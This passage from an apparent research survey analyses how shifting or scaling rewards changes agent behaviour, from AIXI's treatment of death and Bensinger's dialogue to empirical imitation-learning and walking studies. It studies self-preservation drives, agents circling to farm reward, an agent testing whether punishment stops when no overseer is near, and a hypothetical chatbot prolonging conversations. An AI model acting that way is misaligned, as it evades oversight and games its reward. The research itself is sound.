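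The drawback of normalisation is that the agent ignores the possibility of death. In the perilous environment, normalisation raises the agent's estimate of the risky action's chance of returning a reward from 50% to 100%. Always taking the risky action then appears to be worth 2, compared with 1 for the safe action, and no offset changes the difference. If the missing probability really is a chance of death, the agent takes a 50% risk of dying at every step and will almost certainly be dead within ten steps.

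Normalising the mixture makes little difference to computability. An agent needs the probability of the next percept given its history. For sequence prediction, Leike and Hutter report that algorithms can approach these conditional probabilities in the limit whether or not one normalises the mixture. Either way, an algorithm cannot always approach them from one side.

Normalisation can also improve predictions. In their work on embedded agents, Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that uses a single universal mixture to predict both its own actions and its percepts. Drawing on earlier results about sequence prediction, they note that there is an infinite string of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, but the mixture's probability for the repeated bit converges to 1 only if the mixture is normalised.

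Together, the two results show that semimeasure loss need not correspond to any real ending. If the normalised probability of the correct bit tends to 1 and the original probability does not, the original probabilities must repeatedly sum to noticeably less than 1. The string never ends, so interpreting this loss as a chance of death would imply a recurring danger that does not exist. The example is extreme because no computable rule generates the string. For standard AIXI in a computable environment that never ends, the loss does tend to 0.

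### Treating the loss as ignorance

In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter propose leaving the missing probability unassigned. They interpret a semimeasure as a credal set, the set of all probability measures that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. If the semimeasure gives the two possible percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 could belong to either percept or be split between them in any proportion. The probability of the first percept is therefore between 0.6 and 0.7, and the agent does not favor any value in that range.

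To choose an action, the agent still needs a single number for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. For a quantity f that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upwards

The definition adds up, over all heights b, the probability that f is at least b. A second term extends it to negative quantities.

Suppose there is only one step, and the percepts with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 have rewards of 3 and 1. Every permitted reward is at least 1, so the probability of a reward at least as high as any level up to 1 is 1, even though the listed probabilities sum to 0.9. For levels between 1 and 3, the probability is 0.6. The Choquet integral is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. Assigning the missing 0.1 to the lower reward gives the same result, 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, because for the semimeasures considered here the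 Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value in the credal set. The recursive function gives 2.1 because it assigns the missing probability a reward of 0.

By Theorem 11 in Wyeth and Hutter's paper, the Choquet integral of the discounted sum of rewards over a whole history equals the recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none of them negative and one of them 0. When a history breaks off, the worst way to continue it is with a reward of 0 at every later step, which adds nothing to the sum. So with rewards of 0 and 1, an agent that expects to die and an agent that is ignorant and pessimistic behave identically. Their behaviour differs only if 0 is not the lowest possible reward, as when an offset shifts the rewards.

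### What an offset does to the Choquet value

Wyeth and Hutter do not work out the effect of an offset, but it follows from their definitions. Let m be the lowest reward that the agent's set of possible rewards contains. The worst way to fill any gap is with m at every later step. As before, V is the recursive value without the division by Γ, and Γ − L is the expected discount weight of the time after the end. Then

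Choquet value = V + m(Γ − L)

This is the recursive value with a death reward of m. If we replace every reward r in the set with kr + c, the lowest one becomes km + c, and the new Choquet value is

kV + cL + (km + c)(Γ − L) = k[V + m(Γ − L)] + cΓ

The last term is the same for every policy, so an offset cannot change how the Choquet value ranks policies. This is because the offset shifts the reward that the agent assumes after the end by the same amount as all the other rewards.

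The ranking depends instead on m. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the possible rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2, so the risky policy's Choquet value is higher than its recursive value of 2/3, but they do not calculate it. The time after the end has an expected weight of 2/3 and the lowest reward is 1, so the Choquet value is 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. The safe policy is worth 1, so the risky one is better. If the designer adds 0 to the possible rewards, the risky policy is worth only 2/3 and the safe one becomes better, even though the environment never returns 0.

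The table compares the treatments in this environment after an offset of c. In the last row, the added reward of 0 also shifts by c.

| Treatment of the loss | Always taking the safe action | Always taking the risky action | Offset at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive value | 1 + c | (2 + c)/3 | −0.5 |
| Iterative value | 1 + c | 0 | −1 |
| Normalisation | 1 + c | 2 + c | None; the risky action is always better |
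| Choquet, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 + c | 4/3 + c | None; the risky action is always better |
| Choquet, rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 + c | 2/3 + c | None; the safe action is always better |

Any added reward below 0.5 would make the safe policy better. If the designer leaves the added reward at 0 while shifting the other two, the tie at −0.5 returns. So with the Choquet value, the designer no longer has to worry about an offset that shifts the whole set of rewards, but has to decide carefully which rewards belong to the set. A reward that never occurs can change the best policy because every permitted reward counts as possible where the agent's model makes no prediction.

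Under this reading, it is also no longer true that an agent whose rewards are all negative takes a lethal action if it can (Theorem 8). A lethal action has Choquet value mΓ, the lowest value any policy can have, so the agent avoids it at every offset unless every alternative would also give the lowest reward forever. The reward range would then no longer determine the agent's drive for self-preservation, and designers could not use it as a safety mechanism.

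Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not require the agent to assume the worst. An optimistic agent could fill each gap with the highest possible reward. A lethal action would then be worth as much as the best possible life, and the agent would take it at every offset. The pessimistic and optimistic agents are both insensitive to the offset because each ties the death reward to one end of the reward range, but the pessimistic agent avoids death while the optimistic one seeks it. A designer who adopts the ignorance reading to escape the effects of an offset must therefore justify the pessimism separately.

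### Computability and the sign of the rewards

Under the death reading, an algorithm generally cannot approximate an agent's value from below when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter trace this failure to histories that end, because a history that breaks off may be better than the same history with a bad continuation.

The Choquet value avoids this. By Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 16, an algorithm can approximate the Choquet value from below for any non-negative, continuous measure of how good a history is, provided that an algorithm can also approximate the measure and the probabilities from below. Continuity means roughly that events in the distant future make little difference, as with discounted rewards. The theorem does not cover negative rewards, but the formula above extends the result to them. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the Choquet value by Γ, which is a known number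 under geometric discounting, so the algorithm can subtract Γ from its estimate.

Under the death reading, the same shift lowers the value by L, which the algorithm also has to approximate from below. The algorithm can still approximate the shifted value by subtracting one rising estimate from the other, but the difference may move up or down as it converges. The true value is therefore no longer guaranteed to be at least as high as the current estimate.

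Wyeth and Hutter are cautious about how much this matters. The known method for approximating AIXI needs only estimates that eventually converge, though approximation from below helps prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its programs, converges. In any case, one value being easier to compute is no evidence about what happens to an agent when its percepts stop.

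### Which reading is right?

The answer depends on whose probabilities sum to less than one. For AIμ, the semimeasure is by assumption the true environment. If its percept probabilities sum to 0.9, there is a 10% chance that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. Theorems 7 and 8 are about AIμ, so interpreting a missing percept as death fits them.

For AIXI, the gap is in its beliefs and may have nothing to do with the world. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing output because no algorithm can filter them out. When such a program stops, it has failed as a predictor, which gives no reason to think that the agent's percepts will stop. Wyeth and Hutter describe the death reading as the mainstream view, but they write that they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

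They do allow a literal reading, in which each candidate program describes a process that might really stop. Some of AIXI's loss could then be a reasonable estimate of danger. But the mixture adds this loss to the loss from programs that have merely failed, and the two can't be told apart from the total. The claim that AIXI's semimeasure loss is its estimate of its own chance of death is therefore much weaker than the theorems about AIμ. Normalisation isn't a neutral solution either. Wyeth and Hutter say there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and they leave the search for a philosophically justified one to later work.

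### Can AIXI represent its own destruction?

An older objection is that AIXI could not foresee its death even if the loss meant death. Bensinger (2014) sets it out in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Rob B and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Rob B presents the arguments of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and some of Bensinger's own.

AIXI's candidate environments are programs that receive actions and return percepts. AIXI itself is incomputable, so none of these programs can contain it. AIXI can learn a lot about the computer it runs on, for example from a sensor that scans the computer's memory, but it always assumes that its later actions will follow from its definition. It has no hypothesis in which a falling anvil destroys whatever chooses those actions. Rob B suggests that an AIXI that notices grit on its camera lens might smash the camera to see better.

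Xia replies that AIXI doesn't need to understand death as long as it avoids it. A supervisor can lower its rewards as it begins to lift the anvil, or raise them as it moves away from a volcano. AIXI is very good at finding patterns, so after being steered away from eight deadly things, it should recognise a ninth.

Rob B raises several problems with this kind of training:

- Some dangers give no warning. A supervisor can punish a robot for going near any cliff, but not if its job is to rescue climbers.
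- AIXI learns what its supervisors consider deadly. It has no reason to avoid a threat that they would fail to notice.
- Small punishments do not rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. To deter AIXI from checking, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still collect.
- AIXI may notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and test what happens when nobody is there.

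Xia then suggests changing AIXI's hypotheses by deleting every program in which a sign of imminent death is followed by any reward above the lowest. This would assign death the lowest reward, as the Choquet value does, so shifting all the rewards would have no effect. Rob B answers that the programmers would have to list in advance every pattern of pixels that a camera might record just before the agent is destroyed.

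Xia also suggests letting programs halt, with halting representing death. AIXI's semimeasures already allow for this. Rob B answers that a program which reproduces the agent's experience and then halts is always more complex than one that reproduces it and continues. If the instruction to halt takes 20 extra bits, the halting program starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. As long as the agent lives, it never sees an example of halting that would raise this fraction.

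Readers of the dialogue pointed out that AIXI might learn about death in stages. One, itaibn0, imagined an AIXI running on several machines in different places. Whenever a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act there, which gives it evidence that losing machines is bad for it. Rob B had already mentioned that this kind of inference might fail, since some people believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it. Another reader remarked that humans also need to be taught caution, because his children would have come to serious harm without constant supervision. In reply, Bensinger accepted that his criticism "is very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, though neither side proved what AIXI would come to believe.

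If Bensinger is right, an offset has little influence on how AIXI treats its own destruction, because the offset acts only through the probability that the percepts will stop. Suppose that AIXI uses the recursive value function and expects an average reward of 0.3 per step if it leaves the anvil alone. If it drops the anvil on itself, it believes that its percepts will stop at once with probability q, and that otherwise it will receive 0.35 per step. After an offset of c, it leaves the anvil alone when

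0.3 + c > (1 − q)(0.35 + c)

With q = 50%, this holds for any offset above −0.25, so AIXI is safe with its original rewards. With q = 10%, the designer has to add more than 0.15 to every reward, and with q = 1%, more than 4.65. If q is one in a million, as it might be for a 20-bit halting rule, the designer has to add about 50,000, and if q is 0, no offset is large enough.

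## Do trained agents prolong or cut short their episodes when the sign of the reward changes?

Trained agents in several experiments ran until the time limit when their rewards were always positive. When rewards were always negative, agents took the quickest way to end the episode. The lifetime formula predicts both results, but a trained agent, unlike AIμ, does not always find the best policy. An agent that circles without reaching its goal may do so because circling now earns more reward than finishing, which makes the best policy different, or because training never found the better policy. Adding up the rewards for circling and for finishing often shows which is the case.

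### Imitation with rewards of only one sign

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert without a designed reward. A separate program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action in a given situation came from the expert and not from the agent. A fixed formula turns D into the agent's reward, so the agent earns more when its actions pass for the expert's. Three formulas are common:

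| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The positive formula, −log(1 − D), gives rewards of zero or more, and the negative formula, log D, gives rewards of zero or less. The mixed formula is their sum and can have either sign.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that standard algorithms implicitly assign a reward of 0 to the time after an episode ends. They illustrated the effect of the positive reward formula with a three-state task. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before reaching the goal.

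A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal and D close to 0 for the step back. The rewards are then 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the path with the loop has a return of 2.44, so exact imitation is no longer optimal. The loop gives the higher return unless γ is below about 0.73.

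Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, reached the same conclusion for a discriminator that makes no mistakes. It gives a reward of R for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and an expert one, it receives

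γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618. With γ = 0.99, it is almost 50 times as much.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive formula on a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm had to reach a given block in as few steps as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the positive formula and a reward of 0 after the episode ended, the agent completely failed to imitate them. Kostrikov and colleagues' own algorithm, which also learns a reward for the time after the end, quickly succeeded. The failure is therefore better explained by a change in the optimal behaviour than by a lack of data or training.

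Their experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received 0.69 at every step whatever it did. This reward is only an offset, so the best policy is the one that stays up longest.

The agent had no expert data, but it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions. Hopper's score includes a bonus for staying upright, so some of these points came from survival alone. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

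### Episodes that can end in several ways

An agent with negative rewards does well to finish quickly, which is also what many tasks require. The difficulty appears when failure ends the episode too. Jena and colleagues call the tendency to stay in the episode survival bias and the tendency to end it termination bias. They tested for both in five small grid worlds:

- In Empty, the agent has to walk to a goal.
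- In DoorKey, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it.
- In GoToDoor, it has to open the red door out of four, but opening any door ends the episode.
- In RedBlueDoors, it has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode in either case.
- In DistShift, it has to reach a goal without touching lava, which also ends the episode.

The training data came from 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. Jena and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and recorded 20 test runs for each. The table gives the success rates.

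| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive formula | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative formula | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Mixed formula | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

The two constant rewards are the easiest to compare because they differ only by an offset. With 0.69 per step, the best policy is never to finish the episode, and the agents never finished. With −0.69 per step, the best policy is to end it in whatever way is fastest. In Empty, the agent does this by reaching the goal. In RedBlueDoors, it opens the blue door straight away, which explains the success rate of 0%. In GoToDoor, it opens the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues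 give the GoToDoor success rate as 25% in their text and 38% in their table.

In DoorKey, by contrast, reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, so the best policy under −0.69 per step is also the correct one. The agents still succeeded in only 25% of runs because they failed to learn that policy. Every step gives the same negative reward until the agent happens to find the key, open the door and reach the goal, so the reward doesn't guide it there.

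Termination bias was much weaker when the discriminator was trained, and a worked example suggests why. Suppose opening the wrong door has D = 0.01, which gives the agent a reward of −4.6, while each expert-like step has D = 0.5, which gives −0.69. The agent then gets a higher total reward by walking to the right door if that takes at most six more steps, and by opening the wrong door immediately if it takes longer.

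Jena and colleagues recommend the mixed formula, which had the highest or joint-highest success rate in every task. In GoToDoor, it leads the negative formula by only four percentage points, or two or three of the 60 test runs. The last row of the table is their version of Kostrikov and colleagues' repair, and they attribute its poor results to its learning a single reward for all endings, good and bad. They also replaced the original learning method, so the row does not test the original algorithm.

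Average episode lengths support the interpretation of these scores. With the positive formula, episodes always ran to the time limit. In GoToDoor, episodes were shorter and succeeded less often with the negative formula than with the mixed one.

### Simulated walkers that fail under negative rewards

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. In four of them, Ant, BipedalWalker, Hopper and Walker2d, the robot has to keep moving without falling, and a fall ends the episode. In the standard versions of the other two, HalfCheetah and Reacher, episodes have a fixed length. The table shows results for five of the formulas, using five expert runs and the PPO learning algorithm. A score of 1 is roughly the expert's level.

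| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The negative formula failed in all four tasks where the robot can fall and worked in both tasks where episodes cannot end early. Wang does not comment on this pattern, but the lifetime formula predicts it. Even an agent that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert receives −0.69 per step, which adds up to −69 over an endless episode with γ = 0.99. An agent that falls at once receives only the reward for a single bad step, perhaps −4.6, so the optimal behaviour is now to fall rather than walk.

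The mixed formula failed in much the same places, but for a different reason, which Kostrikov and colleagues had already described. At the start of training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so nearly all rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early before they have learned to imitate. Falling is not the best policy under this formula, because a perfect imitator receives 0 per step, which is better than a short run of negative rewards.

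Wang's other experiments fit this distinction. On BipedalWalker, the negative formula failed with all four combinations of learning algorithm and discriminator. The mixed formula did badly with PPO but very well with another learning algorithm, TD3. A better algorithm can overcome a bad start, but it gives the agent no incentive to avoid falling when falling is the best policy.

The formulas D and e^D differ almost only in scale and offset. D runs from 0 to 1 and e^D from 1 to 2.72, so e^D is roughly 1 + 1.7D. Switching from D to e^D barely affected the two fixed-length tasks, but it lowered the score in Walker2d from 1.08 to 0.24 and in Ant from 1.11 to about 0. The optimal behaviour probably did not change, because an agent that imitates a good walker survives as long as one that stands still and earns more at each step. Wang suspects that learning suffers early in training because even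 actions nothing like the expert's earn a reward of at least 1.

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers thought and that the opposite bias is much more common. The choice of tasks limits that conclusion. In the five tasks other than BipedalWalker, success does not end the episode, so an agent with positive rewards has no reason to avoid succeeding. Wang's results therefore do not contradict those from the robot arm or the grid worlds, where finishing the task stops the rewards.

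### Human trainers who give mostly positive rewards

Earlier research found survival bias when people, rather than formulas, supplied the rewards. In Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), a trainer watches an agent and presses one key for a reward of 1 and another for −1. The agent learns to predict these rewards and acts to maximise the predicted rewards.

People tend to give agents more positive than negative reward. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from earlier experiments with Tetris and with mountain car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward.

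If rewards are generous, the total reward around a loop can be positive. An agent without discounting then gains more by circling than by finishing, as with the errors in learned rewards described earlier. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Discounting reduces the problem because it lowers the value of circling. For example, a loop that yields 0.5 per step is worth 50 with γ = 0.99, 5 with γ = 0.9 and about 1.7 with γ = 0.7. If finishing is worth 3, the agent finishes only when γ = 0.7.

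To test this, Knox and Stone trained new agents on the predicted rewards of 19 mountain-car trainers, using different values of γ. Each episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. The agents ended with the worst possible performance for all 19 trainers at γ = 1 and for 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each was moving in a loop.

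Here the behaviour that maximised reward was no longer the one that best achieved the goal. For every trainer, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, but performed worse. Many agents at γ = 1 also began well, but further training led them away from the goal.

The original trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, however, and might have given different rewards to a more farsighted agent. A further experiment removed this weakness by having each trainer teach an agent with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The trainers were online volunteers, 42 of whom remained after exclusions. They taught a simulated robot in a grid of 30 cells, in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. The agent recalculated its plan about 40 times per step, so it nearly always followed the best policy for the rewards it had learned.

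Success fell steadily as γ rose. Significantly more agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. At each value of γ, every trainer whose agent never reached the goal gave a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any trainer whose agent did.

Some trainers adapted. All of them gave mostly positive reward with γ = 0, but most gave mostly negative reward with γ of 0.99 or more. This was often not enough to prevent loops with a positive total reward, and after training, the learned rewards of 35 of the 42 trainers (83%) still contained at least one. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, give this share as 86.6%.

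The 2014 article also reports results for a version of the task in which reaching the goal returned the agent to the start instead of ending the episode, so rewards for later steps still counted towards the value of earlier ones. Performance was then generally high for every γ below 1 and no longer depended on γ. Trainers could now teach an agent with γ = 0.99, which Knox and Stone describe as the first success of its kind. Since the agent could no longer prolong the episode by avoiding the goal, this is strong evidence that the ending had caused the problem. Generous rewards still hindered agents that updated their estimates mainly for nearby states, but they did so by making learning harder, not by changing the best policy.

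### Survival bonuses in simulated walking

Designers of simulated walking tasks often deliberately add an offset to the reward. OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test tasks, gives several of its walking robots a constant bonus at every step until they fall. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania et al., 2018) tested a method that tries random changes to a policy and moves it in the directions that increase its total reward. The bonuses led this method to policies that kept the robot standing still for a thousand steps.

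They describe standing still as a likely local optimum, meaning a policy that beats all similar policies but isn't the best overall. Suppose the bonus is 1 per step and moving forward earns another 2. The totals for three policies, with and without the bonus, are as follows.

| Policy | With the bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0 |
| Walk clumsily and fall after 100 steps | 300 | 200 |
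| Walk steadily for 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Steady walking is best in both columns, so the bonus makes the optimum harder to find without changing it. A robot learning to walk will first walk badly, and with the bonus, a clumsy gait scores much less than standing still, so the search moves away from clumsy gaits. When Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training, their method learned to walk in all the tasks. They also doubt that the published target score for Gym's humanoid robot meaningfully measures walking, since the bonus counts towards it.

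Removing the bonus can make results worse. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker trained with TD3, leaving the bonus out of the test scores to make the comparison fair. The default bonus of 1 gave clearly the best results. Without a bonus, the agent struggled too much to discover a basic gait, which is a failure of learning. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

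The result for the bonus of 5 could have either cause. If walking carries some risk of falling, a large bonus can make standing still the best policy. Suppose walking earns an extra 2 per step but has a 1% chance of a fall after each step, while standing is safe. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

| Bonus per step | Standing still | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 101 |
| 1 | 100 | 151 |
| 5 | 500 | 352 |

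If the agent could learn to walk without falling, walking would be better at every bonus. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the bonus-5 agent with a good walker under the reward that includes the bonus. If the walker scored higher, the bonus-5 agent had failed to find the optimum.

*DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters using motion recordings, ends an episode when a character falls and gives it no reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling as long as the rewards for staying up are positive. It also prevents early training data from consisting mostly of characters struggling on the ground.

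With negative totals, the same rule would encourage falls. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) shows how a designer can avoid this even when the aim is to minimise energy use. The robot's only other objective is to stay close to a reference path. A simple reward would subtract the energy used at each step. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, walking for 500 steps would total −50, while leaving the path at the first step would end the episode at −0.1.

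The researchers instead calculate the reward by multiplying two numbers. The first is 1 while the robot stays near the path and 0 otherwise. The second is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the robot uses less energy. The product is never negative, so a longer run never lowers the total reward. They chose a positive reward for this reason but did not train a robot on the negative version. Wang's simulated walkers are a better source of direct evidence of failure under negative rewards, although the published scores do not show how soon they fell.

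### The undetermined constant in rewards learned from preferences

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change how well the rewards fit people's comparisons of equally long segments of behaviour. Knox and colleagues tested in 2023 whether this matters in practice. They used 30 randomly generated grid worlds with a known true reward, and a computer generated the preferences between three-step segments. The agent can end an episode by reaching a good end state or one of several bad ones.

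One set of models trained only on segments that stopped by the end of an episode. Another set also trained on segments that continued past the end, with extra steps in which nothing happened. Because the true reward for these steps is 0, comparisons that include them show where 0 is on the reward scale.

Agents that treated the learned scores as rewards did poorly when the comparisons left out the steps after the episode ended. Including these steps significantly improved their performance at every training-set size above the smallest, 300 comparisons (p < 0.0007). The plot's caption attributes the improvement to a different method, but this seems to be a mistake, since the main text and appendix both attribute it to these agents. Including these steps also moved the highest learned score in each state closer to 0, where it should be.

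Knox and colleagues computed the policies directly from the learned rewards, without requiring the agents to explore, so this behaviour was not a failure to find the best policy. The policies were good for the learned rewards, but those rewards had their zero point in the wrong place.

A larger test used 90 even smaller grid worlds. The best policy ends the episode in 60 of them and continues forever in the other 30. Knox and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, the length of the segments and the amount of noise across 1,080 runs. In each run they compared an agent that added up the learned scores over time with one that took the action with the highest score. An offset raises the scores of all actions equally, so it cannot affect the second agent.

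The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the total learned score around the best loop explained the difference. When the total was positive, the agent that added up scores never ended the episode, which helped in tasks that should continue and hurt in the rest. When it was negative, the agent always ended the episode, with the opposite effect. In the remaining two runs, both agents were close to optimal. The undetermined constant was therefore harmless in most runs, but where it affected performance, it determined whether the agent ended the episode or avoided ending it.

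Chatbots also learn from human preferences, but with their usual training, adding a constant to the learned reward doesn't change their behaviour. Knox and colleagues point out that developers treat each response as a complete task, in effect setting γ to 0 between one response and the next. Adding 1 to the reward then raises the score of every possible response by the same amount. If a developer instead trained the chatbot to maximise the sum of the same rewards over a whole conversation, the constant would count once per response. With an average reward of 0.2 per response, a conversation of 20 responses would earn 4 and one of 5 would earn 1, so the chatbot would do better to prolong the conversation. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward would change the totals to −6 and −1.5, so it would do better to cut the conversation short.

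## Can rescaling or shifting change behaviour when nothing can end?

When rewards never stop, rescaling or shifting them doesn't change which policy earns the most reward. A trained agent's behaviour can still change because its learning algorithm may find the best policy with one set of rewards and miss it with another. The agent's objective may also include something besides reward, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, and that bonus stays the same size when the rewards are rescaled.

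### Why an offset makes values harder to learn

Many algorithms estimate the value of every action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to all the true values. This doesn't change which action has the highest true value, but the algorithm still has to learn the added amount for each state and action.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop through three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B has a reward of 3 and the other two steps have 0. The table shows the paper's values for A and B, and the values after adding 8 to every reward.

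| γ | Value of A | Value of B | A after adding 8 | B after adding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 46.15 | 43.93 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 91.07 | 88.97 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 901.01 | 898.99 |

The difference between A and B is always about 2. In the last row, a 1% error in either shifted value is about 9, which is enough to hide that difference.

Reward centering removes the common amount by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. If the designer adds c to every reward, the average also rises by c, so the centered rewards stay the same. A running average is accurate enough when the agent learns about the policy it is following, but it can be wrong for Q-learning, which learns about the best policy while sometimes acting at random. For such cases, Naik and colleagues correct the estimate using the same prediction errors that update the values.

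Researchers tested Q-learning on a queue of jobs with four priorities. The agent receives 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on its priority, and 0 for rejecting it. The researchers added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, then removed this offset from the results to compare them. The agent learned at substantially different rates in the five versions without centering, but its performance was similar in all of them with centering. The same pattern appeared in a game of catching falling fruit, where ordinary Q-learning performed well with a long horizon until the rewards were shifted.

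The sizes of the learned values support the explanation. In the original queue task, typical values without centering rose from 27 at γ = 0.9 to 1,434 at γ = 0.999. With centering, they stayed below 1.

Naik and colleagues warn against centering rewards in tasks that can end. In the earlier maze, for example, centering would make every route equally good.

### Larger tasks and larger offsets

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) repeated the test with four widely used algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. In ten of these, the robot can return to its starting position, for example after a fall, but rewards continue afterwards. An offset therefore cannot make falling worthwhile, whereas it could for the walkers whose episodes ended when they fell.

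The table shows how adding 100 to every reward affected three of the tasks. The researchers removed the offset before scoring and measured each agent's lead over a random policy. A change of −100% means the lead disappeared, and a larger drop means the agent did worse than random.

| Task | Centering | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | No | −137% | −126% | −85% | −63% |
| Ant | Yes | −3% | +5% | −2% | +1% |
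| Hopper | No | −54% | −70% | −21% | −28% |
| Hopper | Yes | −1% | −3% | 0% | +1% |
| Humanoid | No | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| Humanoid | Yes | −3% | −8% | −3% | −2% |

Without centering, shifting rewards by +100 or −100 lowered scores in 115 of 120 cases across all tasks and algorithms. The five increases were all in tasks that none of the algorithms had learned well without the shift. An offset of 100 is extreme, however, since the best agents in Ant earned about 7 per step, and with γ = 0.99 the offset added 10,000 to every value.

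With centering, the offset changed scores by less than 8% in all ten tasks where the robot can return to the start. Wan and colleagues conclude that centered algorithms are not sensitive to offsets at all, but some scores still changed considerably in Swimmer, a task without resets. Centering only partly solved the problem of long horizons. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced PPO's score in Ant by 14% with centering and by 34% without it.

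### An offset as a starting guess

An offset also affects which actions the agent tries. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives a reward of 2. The agent initially estimates both values as 0, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and happens to try A first. A's estimate rises above 0, so the agent never tries B. If the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, A's reward becomes −2 and its estimate falls below 0. The agent then tries B, and after some switching it settles on B.

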